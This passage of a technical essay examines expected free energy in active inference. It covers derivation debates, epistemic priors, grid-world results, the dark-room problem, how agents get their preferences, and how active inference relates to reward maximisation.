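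Over 100 episodes, sophisticated inference achieved the best outcome 95 per cent of the time. An agent that scored fixed sequences by G did so in only 12 per cent of episodes, even though it could replan after every real observation. It visited the cue in only 55 per cent of episodes, because no fixed sequence makes good use of it. Nuijten and de Vries also built an agent that minimises a free energy over future states and actions together, without a tree search, and it achieved the best outcome in 98 per cent of episodes. When they forced its later actions to be independent of the future states and the location of the goal, it still visited the cue every time but achieved the best outcome in only 1 per cent of episodes.

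The result supports their explanation, but the size of the gap depends on details of the set-up. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), the fixed-sequence method succeeded in 61 per cent of episodes in an almost identical maze, compared with 94 per cent for sophisticated inference.

Fixed sequences can be enough in simpler problems. The same paper reports a test in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, where moves always work as intended and only a cue carries information about the reward. "Cue, then left" has a better G than "left" because going straight to an arm yields no epistemic value. The agent goes to the cue, makes a new plan and then goes to the correct arm. Fixed-sequence planning and sophisticated inference both succeeded in all 200 episodes, while two methods with no epistemic terms never visited the cue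 and succeeded about half the time.

A full search soon requires a lot of computation. Nine actions and a horizon of twelve steps give about 280 billion fixed sequences, even before branching on observations. This is one reason to want planning to use the same message passing as inference, which is possible only if G can be written as a free energy.

### Does G follow from maximising evidence?

In the 2017 scheme, G sets the agent's prior over plans. Minimising F then makes the agent favour low-G plans because the designer has given it the belief that it will follow them. Showing that G follows from maximising evidence requires deriving that prior.

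Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked what ordinary free energy would become if one carried it into the future unchanged. They required it to have the two properties that make F useful. Minimising it should bring the agent's beliefs closer to the true posterior, and it should bound the log evidence of future observations. Their answer is the *free energy of the future*:

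FEF(π) = Σ q(o, s | π) ln [q(s | o, π) / (p(s | o) p*(o))]

This differs from G in one place. The top of the fraction is the belief that the agent expects to hold after the observation, where G has the belief before it. The difference between the two quantities is exactly the epistemic value:

G = FEF − epistemic value

Ordinary free energy penalises complexity, so changing a belief lowers free energy only if accuracy improves by more than complexity grows. The free energy of the future keeps this sign and therefore penalises expected information gain as complexity. Expected free energy, G, reverses the sign, so information gain counts as a benefit.

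With exact inference, the free energy of the future is the expected log-preference with its sign reversed. In the two-door example, "open left" scores 0 and looking at the cue before choosing a door scores −3, so an agent that minimises this quantity still looks first. But looking at the cue and then stopping scores 0, while G gives it −0.69. Maximising evidence for the agent's preferences therefore explains why it should seek information that it can use, but not why information should have value in itself, as it does under G.

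The reversed sign also means that G is not an upper bound on the surprisal of future observations under the preferences. With exact inference, G equals the expected surprisal minus the epistemic value, so lowering G need not raise the evidence. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) recommends the free energy of the expected future as a more principled objective than G. It compares the whole predicted future with a preferred one and also rewards information.

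A second difficulty is that the literature has no single G. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, list four published formulations:

- risk over observations plus ambiguity
- risk over states plus ambiguity
- minus information gain minus the expected log-preference
- minus the entropy of the predicted states minus an "expected energy", the expected log-probability of the predicted states and observations under the agent's preferences

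They looked for a single definition that would yield all four formulations. The first yields all four, but nobody has justified it, and it restricts what an agent can prefer. Suppose an unreliable cue reads "left" with probability 0.8 if the food is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. Whatever the agent believes about the food, the probability of a "left" cue lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A preference for getting a "left" cue 95 per cent of the time would be inconsistent with the agent's own model. The second definition has a known justification but yields only two of the formulations: risk over states plus ambiguity, and the version with expected energy.

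The choice can change what an agent does. Suppose an animal prefers to be on the left with probability 0.9 and gets the same unreliable cue about where it is. This implies a preference for a "left" cue of 0.74. One plan is certain to take it to the left, while the other does so three times in four:

| Plan | Risk over states | Risk over observations |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to reach the left | 0.105 | 0.010 |
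| Reaches the left with probability 0.75 | 0.092 | 0.020 |

Both plans have the same ambiguity. An agent that measures risk over states prefers the less reliable plan, while an agent that measures it over observations prefers the certain one.

Champion and colleagues trace some of the confusion to notation. Papers write P(o) both for the probability that the model gives to an observation and for the agent's preference for it. For an agent about to open a door, the model's probability of finding food is 0.5. The agent's preference for food would be 0.998 if food and an empty room were the only possible observations. Bayes' rule applies to the model's probability, and a derivation that substitutes the preference without saying so is no longer valid. The slogan about maximising evidence is ambiguous in the same way, because the evidence can be for a model of what will happen or for a different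 model of what the agent wants. The same agent can use both models.

### The reply from physics

Supporters of G have two replies. One is based on how a physical system that keeps its characteristic form will probably behave. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives G as an upper bound on the surprisal of the system's future internal states and actions. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes G as "a fairly universal objective function" for the most likely paths of these states and actions.

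The derivation applies most cleanly to *precise agents*, whose internal states and actions respond to what they sense with no random variation of their own. Their behaviour adds no uncertainty once their sensations are known, so the uncertainty about the whole agent, given the state of its surroundings, is just the uncertainty about its sensations. This is the ambiguity. The rest of the expression is the risk, which measures how far the surroundings would depart from those in which such an agent is usually found. Courses of action that are low in both ambiguity and risk are the most likely.

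In this derivation, the ambiguity term does not come from the designer's preferences. However, the derivation does not answer the question Millidge and colleagues asked, because it concerns the probability of an agent's behaviour given that the agent persists, whereas their bound concerns the evidence of future observations under a plan. It also depends on the free energy principle's assumptions about persistence and boundaries, which an engineer's robot may not meet. Its risk term concerns external states, so it does not justify every formula called expected free energy.

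### Epistemic priors

The other reply keeps F and changes the model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries add three *epistemic priors* to the agent's model of the future, alongside its preferences. The first favours plans that keep many future states possible, the second favours states in which observations are predictable, and the third favours observations from which the agent would learn about unknown parameters. Each is the exponential of an entropy or a divergence. For example, the prior for a plan is proportional to exp(H), where H is the entropy of the states the agent expects under that plan.

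With these priors, the ordinary free energy of the enlarged model equals the expected G plus a complexity term and a constant. The complexity term penalises forecasts that depart from what the agent has learned about how the world works. De Vries concludes that, given these modelling choices, choosing plans by G "does not introduce a new principle".

The algebra is correct, but the result depends mostly on the commitments. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to produce G. A designer could build almost any goal into a free energy in the same way. For example, a prior proportional to exp(−n), where n is the number of left turns in a plan, would make an agent that minimises free energy avoid left turns, but nobody would say that avoiding left turns follows from maximising evidence.

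The priors are also unusual because they depend on the posterior, so the agent has to recalculate them as its beliefs change, until priors and posterior agree. Nuijten and colleagues found that standard optimisation converged reliably in their tests. The construction lets an agent plan with the same tools it uses for perception, so engineers can improve those tools for both purposes at once.

### The theorem of June 2026

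A follow-up paper makes the extra commitments explicit. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, prove that the epistemic priors amount to adding a few entropies to ordinary free energy. They then show that these additions still do not produce a proper planner, which needs another correction. For each time step, with a for the action, s for the state, s′ for the previous state and θ for unknown parameters, the full objective is

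F + H[a | s′] + 2H[o | s, θ] − H[o | s] − H[s | s′, a]

The first added term is the planning correction, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues introduced in 2024. Ordinary free energy rewards leaving actions undecided, because a belief spread over many actions has more entropy. Suppose that turning left leads to a choice between outcomes with log-preferences of 3 and −3, and turning right leads to 2.5 whatever the agent does next. With no prior bias between the next actions, ordinary inference values the left turn at 2.31, the log of the average of the exponentials of 3 and −3, so turning right scores higher. But an agent that turned left would choose the next action that gives 3. The planning correction removes the reward for leaving actions undecided, so the left turn scores 3.

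The other three terms are the epistemic corrections. One copy of H[o | s, θ] is the ambiguity. The other copy, combined with −H[o | s], rewards *novelty*, the information that observations are expected to give about the parameters. If the location of the food in the two-door example is an unknown parameter, the cue has an entropy of 0.69 before the agent knows the location and zero afterwards, so its novelty is 0.69. The last term rewards keeping several future states possible, and this term is part of risk but not of expected preference.

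The theorem goes a long way towards settling the dispute over derivation. Minimising the free energy of a predictive model with preferences gives neither planning nor curiosity. An agent needs the planning correction to choose well among its own future actions, and the epistemic corrections to give information the value it has in G. The latter can also be called priors without changing the numbers, but they are still an addition to evidence maximisation. Nuijten and colleagues, who include de Vries, write that what is specific to active inference "lives entirely" in the choice of entropy correction.

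### What the corrections do in grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections in three small simulated worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each method.

*Frozen Lake* is a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with two hidden holes. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Its sensors detect holes less reliably at a distance, but it can use a move to run a scan that makes all its sensors almost perfect from then on.

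In *RockSample*, the agent crosses another four-by-four grid, this one containing three rocks, each equally likely to be good or bad. Collecting a good rock earns 2 points, collecting a bad one loses 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. The agent can also check whether a rock is good. The result is always right if the agent is standing on the rock, and right three times in four from two squares away.

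*Wumpus World* has four pits, a monster and a piece of gold. A breeze means a pit is next to the agent, but doesn't indicate in which direction. A scan makes the signals clearer for one step only.

| Objective | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary free energy | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
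| With planning and state-entropy corrections | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier scheme, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier scheme is the group's previous method, which includes the planning correction and a reward for low ambiguity but none for novelty. It does as well as the full objective on Frozen Lake because a scan permanently changes the sensors, so the agent can predict that it will be in a state with clearer observations. A check in RockSample changes only what the agent knows, so only a method that rewards novelty makes one. All the others go straight to the exit and collect a single point. The full objective finds 98.7 per cent of the good rocks.

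In Wumpus World, the full objective's success rate of 40.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37.7 to 43.7) is clearly better than the best baseline's 24.0 per cent, but the agent still fails more often than it succeeds. Its model also contained a list of the 25 layouts that could occur, which made the task easier because the agent only had to work out which one it was in. On Frozen Lake, the list had 15 layouts.

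The corrections also make the calculation less stable. Some of them push the beliefs in opposite directions, so the usual guarantees for message passing no longer apply. Nuijten and colleagues had to slow the updates, tuning the amount separately for each method and world. On Frozen Lake, the full method settled in every trial run at the best setting, but in only a fifth of runs at the most cautious setting.

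Corrections of this kind do not always matter. In the earlier paper, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries also tested a larger problem, DoorKey, in which the agent sees only the squares around it and must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The version with epistemic priors and the version with only the planning correction both succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes, while the version using ordinary free energy succeeded in 4 per cent. The agent came across the key and the door as it moved around, so a reward for information did not raise its success rate.

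The baselines in the three grid worlds are all versions of the same method with parts removed. They show what each correction contributes, but none of them plans over belief states. A planner that does so treats its own uncertainty as part of the situation and works out how each possible observation would change its later choices. It can therefore choose to check something without any reward for information. In the two-door example, it would look at the cue first, because the expected payoff is 3 for looking and 0 for guessing.

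RockSample shows how much this matters. The baselines assign no value to checking a rock because, within their plans, later actions can depend on the agent's position but not on the reading. Collecting an unchecked rock loses half a point on average, so the best plan they can represent is to leave. Yet an agent could walk to each rock, check it while standing on it and collect it only if it was good. With 1.5 good rocks on average, this routine would earn 4 points, 3 from rocks and 1 for leaving. It needs no epistemic term and fits within the 25 moves allowed. The full objective's score of 4.01 is therefore about as good as any method could achieve, and a reward-maximising planner over belief states should match it.

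The full objective achieves the same result differently. Its plans also cannot make later actions depend on the reading, but the agent checks a rock because novelty lowers the score, then makes a new plan using the reading. Novelty substitutes for working out in advance what the agent would do with each answer. This could be an advantage in problems where searching through all possible answers would take too long, but the June experiments did not test this because they did not compare computing time with that of a belief-state planner.

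## Where do the preferences come from, and why not sit in a dark room?

The agent in the two-door example looks for food because its designer gave food a log-preference of +3. Without that number, the theory seems to imply that an agent that seeks probable observations could find a dark, silent room, where each moment is just like the last, and stay there until it starved. Animals do not behave like this, and critics of active inference call the mismatch the *dark-room problem*.

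*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston replies that the objection confuses the entropy of the sensations themselves, which is zero in a dark room, with their average surprisal under the animal's own model, which can be high there. If the model gives each hour a 0.9 probability of light and 0.1 of darkness, an hour in the dark has a surprisal of 2.30, against 0.11 for an hour in the light. An animal that expects a rich, stimulating environment will therefore leave, while a cave animal, which has the opposite expectations, will stay. Friston points out that such cave animals exist.

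This answers the simple form of the objection, but only if the expectation of light resists evidence. Suppose the animal learns by counting hours of light and darkness, starting with tallies of 9 and 1. After 90 hours in the dark the tallies are 9 and 91, so darkness now has a probability of 0.91 and going outside would be surprising.

Thornton instead objects that almost any behaviour reduces surprisal under some model. He imagines four camera robots that see a pink blob at a football stadium. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, another does nothing, a third wanders off and finds a tartan flag to look at, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees. All four are minimising surprisal. Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it.

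If model evidence were the only criterion, though, the best creature would be one that expects darkness and sits in it. Its average surprisal is zero, which no creature in a changing world can match. Such creatures don't exist because they would starve. Friston more or less accepts this when he says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can survive in dark rooms, a tautology he calls deliberate and compares to natural selection. So natural selection, rather than model evidence, explains why most animals expect light.

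### The exchange of 2020

The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*, directing it at predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain minimises prediction error. They rejected the obvious answer that hunger would drive the agent out, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quoted the philosopher Colin Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

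Sun and Firestone concede that an agent would leave a dark room if it predicted that it doesn't linger in them. But a theorist can supply a prediction like that for any behaviour, saying that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, or give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. The psychologist B. F. Skinner similarly said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcing" then explains nothing, and Sun and Firestone think "predicted" risks explaining nothing too.

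Two groups replied. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue that agents need optimistic predictions. For example, a body that keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine will keep foraging. They deny that this explanation is empty, because once researchers have specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. That would be a test if researchers wrote down the expectations before observing the behaviour, but the letter does not do this for any organism.

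Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, appeal to curiosity instead. An agent that minimises expected free energy leaves the room because it can learn something outside. The two-door example supports this, since without preferences, looking at the cue scores −0.69 and a room with nothing to learn scores 0. Seth and colleagues add that the epistemic terms arise naturally from the mathematics. Yet three of the four also wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which found that extending ordinary free energy into the future penalises information gain. The reply therefore works for agents that have the extra epistemic term. It also stops working once there is nothing left to learn, when the cue scores 0 as well, and it doesn't explain why the agent would come home to eat.

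Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer both letters. They imagine a dark room with a drip and a thermostat, so that every bodily expectation is met, and doubt that anyone would stay even then. They argue that if the agent also expects friends and hikes, "optimistic" just means "what the agent wants", and desires have been reintroduced under another name. Evolution does not explain an ascetic who looks forward to a day of solitary meditation rather than a feast. Nor does long-term curiosity explain why people replay a favourite song, or why someone who is terminally ill takes one last exciting trip.

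*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends self-evidencing but is critical of the talk of optimism, pointing out that an agent drawn to dark rooms would count as an optimist too.

The charge of triviality weakens the claim to explain all motivation with one principle. It does much less damage to particular models, because a researcher can estimate an animal's preferences in one experiment and use them to predict its choices in another, as a theory based on reward also has to do. Seth and colleagues call the free energy principle a framework, not a testable hypothesis. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, separately worries that a formula can fit behaviour perfectly without describing the mechanism. A brain cannot wait for repeated rounds of error correction to settle on an answer when a lion is approaching.

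### Can a belief do the work of a desire?

Every version of the reply encodes a desire as a prior belief. Many philosophers think this confuses two states that ought to respond to the world in opposite ways. If there is no milk in the fridge, you should give up any belief that there is, but if you want milk there, you should go and buy some. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*.

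If thirst is only a prediction that one is about to drink, the agent can remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it takes less effort. Van de Cruys and colleagues say the choice depends on confidence. The agent acts on predictions it holds with high precision and revises the others. They describe a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, discovers that she isn't, and adjusts, treating what began as a goal as a belief to be revised.

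*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes a dilemma that Klein sees here. To make someone drink, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to persist through long spells of thirst without water, yet she has to drop it as soon as she learns that the water is contaminated. She could add exceptions for contaminated water, religious fasts, hunger strikes and so on, but it is hard to believe that anyone keeps such a list.

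Junker and colleagues think the dispute has gone wrong because there are two theories. In the "optimistic" one, the agent uses a single set of predictions both to anticipate what will happen and to drive action, and Klein's dilemma applies in full. In the theory built on expected free energy, the agent stores its predictions and preferences separately. Standard programs keep the link from states to observations in an array called A, the effects of actions in B, and preferences in C. If C favours seeing red and the agent explores a world where everything is blue, it learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Such an agent has beliefs and desires in the ordinary, "humean" sense (after the philosopher David Hume).

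Separating predictions from preferences also deals with an objection that Sun and Firestone raise about pessimism. Someone expects to drink too much tonight and leaves most of her cash at home to prevent it. If predictions fulfil themselves, her expectation should lead her to drink more. Suppose she predicts a 0.8 chance of overdrinking with a full wallet and 0.2 with little cash, while her preference distribution gives overdrinking a probability of 0.1. The risk is 1.36 for the full wallet and 0.04 for little cash, so she leaves the cash behind. With only one distribution, the 0.8 would be her target as well as her forecast, and avoiding overdrinking would be the surprising outcome.

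Some of the field's own language hides this. The 2022 textbook *Active Inference*, quoted by Junker and colleagues, describes an agent's favouring one plan over another as "simply a belief about what it expects to do". But the technical sense of "belief" doesn't specify whether the distribution is supposed to match the world or the agent is supposed to make the world match the distribution. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) defend the theory's compatibility with ordinary talk of beliefs and desires, although its equations contain no term for desire. The defence seems right, but although one kind of mathematical object can play both roles, the agent still needs two of them, so the theory loses the promised simplification of replacing beliefs and desires with a single state.

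### Evolution, experience and designers

Separating out the preferences doesn't explain where they come from. For animals, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) names two sources, natural selection and learning. Selection explains an aversion to dehydration well, because animals without one left fewer descendants. But selection favours reproduction over persistence. A female octopus stops eating while she guards her eggs, and then dies. One can write a prior that makes her fast unsurprising, but she has that prior because it helps her eggs survive.

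Learning has to account for much of the rest, including the ascetic's preferences. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that repetition strengthens habits and that people take on expectations from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, an ideological expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily ones. This is plausible as a description, but an engineer would need a rule for updating C. If the agent stored its preferences as tallies and added one for whatever it observed, it would come to want whatever it had seen most often, and an agent locked in a dark room would learn to like it. To avoid this, the agent needs something that marks some experiences as better than others, which is already a preference.

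In artificial agents, the preferences usually come from a designer. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) shows that free energy is at its minimum when an agent's beliefs fit its surroundings and, if the agent has preferences, it also gets what it prefers.

### Soft, hard and shaped goals

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) studies how a designer's choice of preferences affects an agent, which few researchers had looked at before. Its agents start in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and have to reach the bottom right corner, four moves away. They always know where they are, but have to learn what their moves do. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six reach the goal.

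A *hard* preference puts nearly all the probability on the goal tile. A *soft* one spreads it out, with more on tiles nearer the goal. With *goal shaping*, the agent gets a different preference for each time step, and together these mark out a path. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents for 200 episodes in each of the four combinations: hard or soft preferences, with or without goal shaping.

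With hard, shaped goals, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft, shaped goals took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, the success rate collapsed at around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60 per cent in most episodes. The agents without shaping spent 15 per cent of their time on the goal tile with soft goals and 14.2 per cent with hard ones. An agent can reach the goal only on the last of an episode's five steps, so the maximum is 20 per cent and these figures correspond to success in roughly 75 and 71 per cent of episodes. The difference means little with only ten agents per group.

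The collapse has an interesting cause. Risk compares where the agent expects to be with where it wants to be, and a vague forecast overlaps a little with everything. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal tile 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. Adding up the risk over four moves gives:

| Plan | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Known to follow the marked path to the goal | 13.9 | 0.3 |
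| Could lead to any tile, as far as the agent knows | 7.6 | 7.6 |

Without shaping, the known route scores badly because the agent is certain that its first three steps won't land on the goal tile. The agent therefore rates a plan it knows nothing about above one that works. Other terms in the score partly offset this mistake, and softer goals reduce it. The mistake also makes the agents explore. Those without shaping eventually found all six routes and learned more about the grid, while the shaped agents mostly kept to one route.

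Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They match soft and hard goals to frequent and rare rewards, and goal shaping to the reward shaping already used in RL. The correspondence rests on the mathematics of G, and the grid experiment doesn't prove it. But the experiment does show that designers of active inference agents face a familiar job, since the agents that performed best were the ones that had been given the route.

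### Maximum occupancy

Perhaps an agent could do without preferences. Under the *maximum occupancy principle*, it keeps as many future paths open as it can. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared this principle with active inference on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. Each step cost one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and an agent with no energy died. Food came and went at random, and the agent could tell whether a source had any only by standing on it. The active inference agent's preferences gave equal probability to every state except death, which got a very low probability.

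When it chose its actions with high precision, the active inference agent settled at one food source and stayed there. At the highest setting it survived for an average of 4,883 steps. At low precision it behaved more randomly, visited both sources in 80 to 85 per cent of episodes and, at the lowest setting, survived for 539 steps. The maximum occupancy agent visited both in 94 per cent. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also compared it with the active inference agent whose lifespan came closest:

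| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

An even preference over places doesn't send an agent around all of them, because G scores each step separately, and moving to one tile with certainty carries the same risk as moving to another with certainty. Staying at one food source also yields more information than walking to the other. The food at a source changes with probability 0.2 at each step, so an agent standing there gains about 0.50 in information every step. The walk to the other corner takes eight steps and yields at most 0.69 on arrival. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that an active inference agent should roam more in a world with uncertainty spread across it.

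The researchers also chose the penalty for death. The preference they had given to death implies a penalty of 1,382, but they used 100, which represents a much milder dislike. At 1,382 the agents lived longer and roamed less, and at zero the less precise ones preferred starving to being full. The highly precise agents behaved much the same at all of these values, so their attachment to one source doesn't depend on the penalty.

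The maximum occupancy agent also has built-in values. In these experiments, its score counted only the variety of its own actions, which is greatest when all five moves are equally likely. A well-fed agent therefore scores best by moving at random, and on a small grid this often takes it from one corner to the other. It avoids starvation because the designers left a dead agent with only one action. If it were in Sun and Firestone's dark room, with the drip and the thermostat, and still had its five moves, it would have no reason to leave.

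## How does maximising evidence differ from maximising reward?

If specifying preferences for an active inference agent is much the same as designing a reward for an RL agent, any real difference must lie in how the agents use those preferences and rewards. Proponents of each approach have presented the other as a special case of their own.

In the white paper, Friston and colleagues describe Bayesian RL, in which an agent keeps beliefs about whatever it doesn't know, as a special case of active inference. In this case, the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and hardly cares about the rest. They think intelligent creatures have many preferences of different strengths, such as a strong one for not being eaten and a mild one for coffee over tea. On this view, intelligence has more to do with satisfying many constraints at once than with maximising a single quantity.

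Maximising evidence differs less from maximising reward than it sounds. A reward function can give every outcome a number, for example −1,000 for being eaten, 2 for coffee and 1 for tea. An active inference agent also adds up its preferences to give each plan a single score.

*Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the opposite claim, that active inference is RL with a particular objective. The paper rederives the objective as a combination of three parts, one for learning how the world responds to actions, one for steering the agent towards a desired distribution of states, and one for keeping its actions varied. It identifies the first with ordinary model learning and the other two with maximum-entropy policy search, an established RL method in which, on this account, the desired distribution plays the role of the reward function. It also argues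 that applications of active inference to AI have largely rederived exploration methods that RL researchers already had.

Akgül and colleagues use active inference to build an RL algorithm of their own, but their derivation makes the preferred observations independent of the hidden states. An observation then carries no information about those states, so epistemic value, the source of the agent's curiosity, disappears. They have therefore shown that active inference without epistemic value is a known kind of RL, but not what the full expected free energy, G, is equivalent to.

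### Turning rewards into preferences

The usual translation makes the preference for an outcome proportional to the exponential of its reward R:

p*(o) = exp[R(o)] / Σ exp[R(o′)]

Suppose an agent can be in either of two states and always knows which. It gets a reward of 1.386 for each step in the first state and nothing in the second. Exponentiating these rewards gives 4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. The logarithms of the preferences are −0.223 and −1.609, which are the original rewards minus 1.609. If all plans have the same number of steps, subtracting this constant doesn't affect their ranking, so reward and log-preference are interchangeable so far.

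A designer can also leave the reward signal unchanged and treat it as something the agent observes. According to Torresan and colleagues, this is common when researchers try active inference on standard RL problems. The agent prefers to observe high rewards, and learns which states produce them by keeping tallies.

De Vries complains that a standard RL agent has no principled way to resolve uncertainty about whether its reward function is correct. An active inference agent can find out where the reward signal comes from, but so can an RL agent that learns a model of its rewards. In both cases, the designer has already decided the signal is worth having.

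The two approaches respond differently when the designer rescales the rewards. Doubling both rewards in the example doesn't change what a reward maximiser does, because the first state still has the higher reward. But the exponentials become 16 and 1, so the preferences change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06, which can change what an agent that minimises G does.

### The 80/20 split

Because the agent always knows its state, there is no ambiguity, and G is just the risk. With the original preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, two ways of behaving score as follows:

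| Behaviour | Expected log-preference | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the first state | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| In the first state with probability 0.8 | −0.500 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected log-preference spends all its time in the first state, while one that minimises risk splits its time 80/20 to match the preference distribution. The two scores differ by the entropy of the agent's state, which is zero for the first agent and 0.500 for the second.

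The 80/20 split has to hold at each step, not just on average. An agent that repeatedly spent four steps in the first state and then one in the second would be in the first state 80 per cent of the time, but its position at any given step would be certain. Its average risk would be 0.500, which is higher than if it never left the first state.

So the agent has to randomise, and not every active inference agent does. If the result of each move is certain, moving to the first state has a G of 0.223 and moving to the second has a G of 1.609. An agent that always takes the move with the lowest G stays in the first state, as a reward maximiser would. An agent that chooses moves with probability proportional to exp(−G) goes to the first state 80 per cent of the time.

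If actions have uncertain results, even an agent that never randomises can behave differently from a reward maximiser. Suppose one lever always leads to the first state, and another leads there with probability 0.8 and otherwise to the second state. The risk minimiser pulls the second lever, even though this carries a one-in-five chance of reaching the state it prefers less.

This makes sense if the preferences describe how a creature normally lives. An animal that spends 80 per cent of its time in its burrow and 20 per cent outside would be in trouble if it never went out. It makes much less sense for a delivery robot whose designer wrote 0.8 for "parcel delivered" and 0.2 for "parcel dropped" to mean only that delivery was better.

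### A straight line and a bowl

Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) proved in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* that this extra entropy term is the general difference between G and an ordinary reward, at least when the agent's model is fixed. A Markov decision process is a POMDP in which the agent knows the true state.

The proof describes a policy, here a rule from states to actions, using a table. For each time step, the table lists the probability that the agent is in a given state and takes a given action. The probability of being in a state must equal the probability of having arrived there, so not every table is possible. These constraints are linear, so the possible tables form a shape with flat sides and sharp corners.

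Expected reward is linear in the visits because it multiplies each entry in the table by its reward and adds up the results. A linear score always has a best point at a corner of the shape, and a corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. The preference and ambiguity terms in G are linear too, but the remaining term, the negative entropy of the agent's state at each step, is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. The lowest point of G can therefore lie away from the corners, where the policy randomises.

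In the two-state example, let x be the probability of being in the first state. Expected log-preference increases linearly with x, so it is highest at x = 1. Risk follows a U-shaped curve and is lowest at x = 0.8.

A bowl has no false bottoms, so an algorithm can work its way down step by step. Milosevic and colleagues do this by solving a series of RL problems. At each round, the reward for a state is its log-preference minus the logarithm of how likely the current policy is to be there, plus a constant. For the two states, leaving out the constant, this gives:

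| Current probability of the first state | Reward for the first state | Reward for the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 0.95 | −0.17 | 1.39 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent's model gives a probability of 80% to being in one state and 20% to being in another. If the agent divides its time equally, it should visit the first state more, and if it is nearly always in the first state, it should visit the second more. At 80/20 it gains nothing by changing. A fixed reward for each state would not have this effect, because equal rewards would make every split equally good and unequal rewards would favour always being in the state with the higher reward.

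Milosevic and colleagues also compared the two objectives on a five-by-five grid, with preferences that fell with distance from a goal. The RL agent planned a direct path to the goal, whereas the agent minimising G spread its planned visits over the grid.

The proof assumes that the agent can choose each action based on its current state and that its model stays fixed during planning. It covers partly hidden worlds by having the agent plan over inferred states, adding its history to the state if necessary. An agent that keeps relearning its model from its own experience changes the planning problem, because its policy determines what data it collects. For this case, Milosevic and colleagues prove that there is a policy that relearning and replanning would leave unchanged, provided the learned model changes smoothly with the policy, but they do not prove that an agent would ever reach it.

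### When the two coincide

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, asked when an active inference agent would also maximise reward. The group includes Friston. They multiply the rewards by a number β before turning them into preferences:

p*(s) ∝ exp[βR(s)]

In the two-state example, the preference for the first state is 0.8 when β is 1, 0.94 when β is 2 and 0.999 when β is 5. As β grows without limit, all the preference goes to the most rewarding states, and any sequence of actions that minimises G also maximises expected reward. The rest of G then matters only among equally rewarding sequences, where the agent chooses those that leave its future states most varied and, in a POMDP, also favours those whose observations are least ambiguous.

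The result requires the agent to know how its actions affect the world and to infer states exactly. Even then, the fixed sequence of actions with the most expected reward may not be the best way to behave. The standard scheme scores each action by adding up exp(−G) over every sequence that begins with it, including sequences the agent would abandon after seeing where it had ended up. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this scheme maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further.

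Sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite number of steps. In the limit, its search from the last move back to the present becomes *backward induction*, which Ernst Zermelo developed in 1913 to prove a theorem about chess.

The white paper is right that reward maximisation is a special case, if this means a limit that a suitable planner can approach. The critics are also right if RL includes objectives with an entropy term or rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs, both of which RL researchers have studied for years. Which framework contains the other therefore depends mostly on how broadly one defines RL.

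### What information is worth

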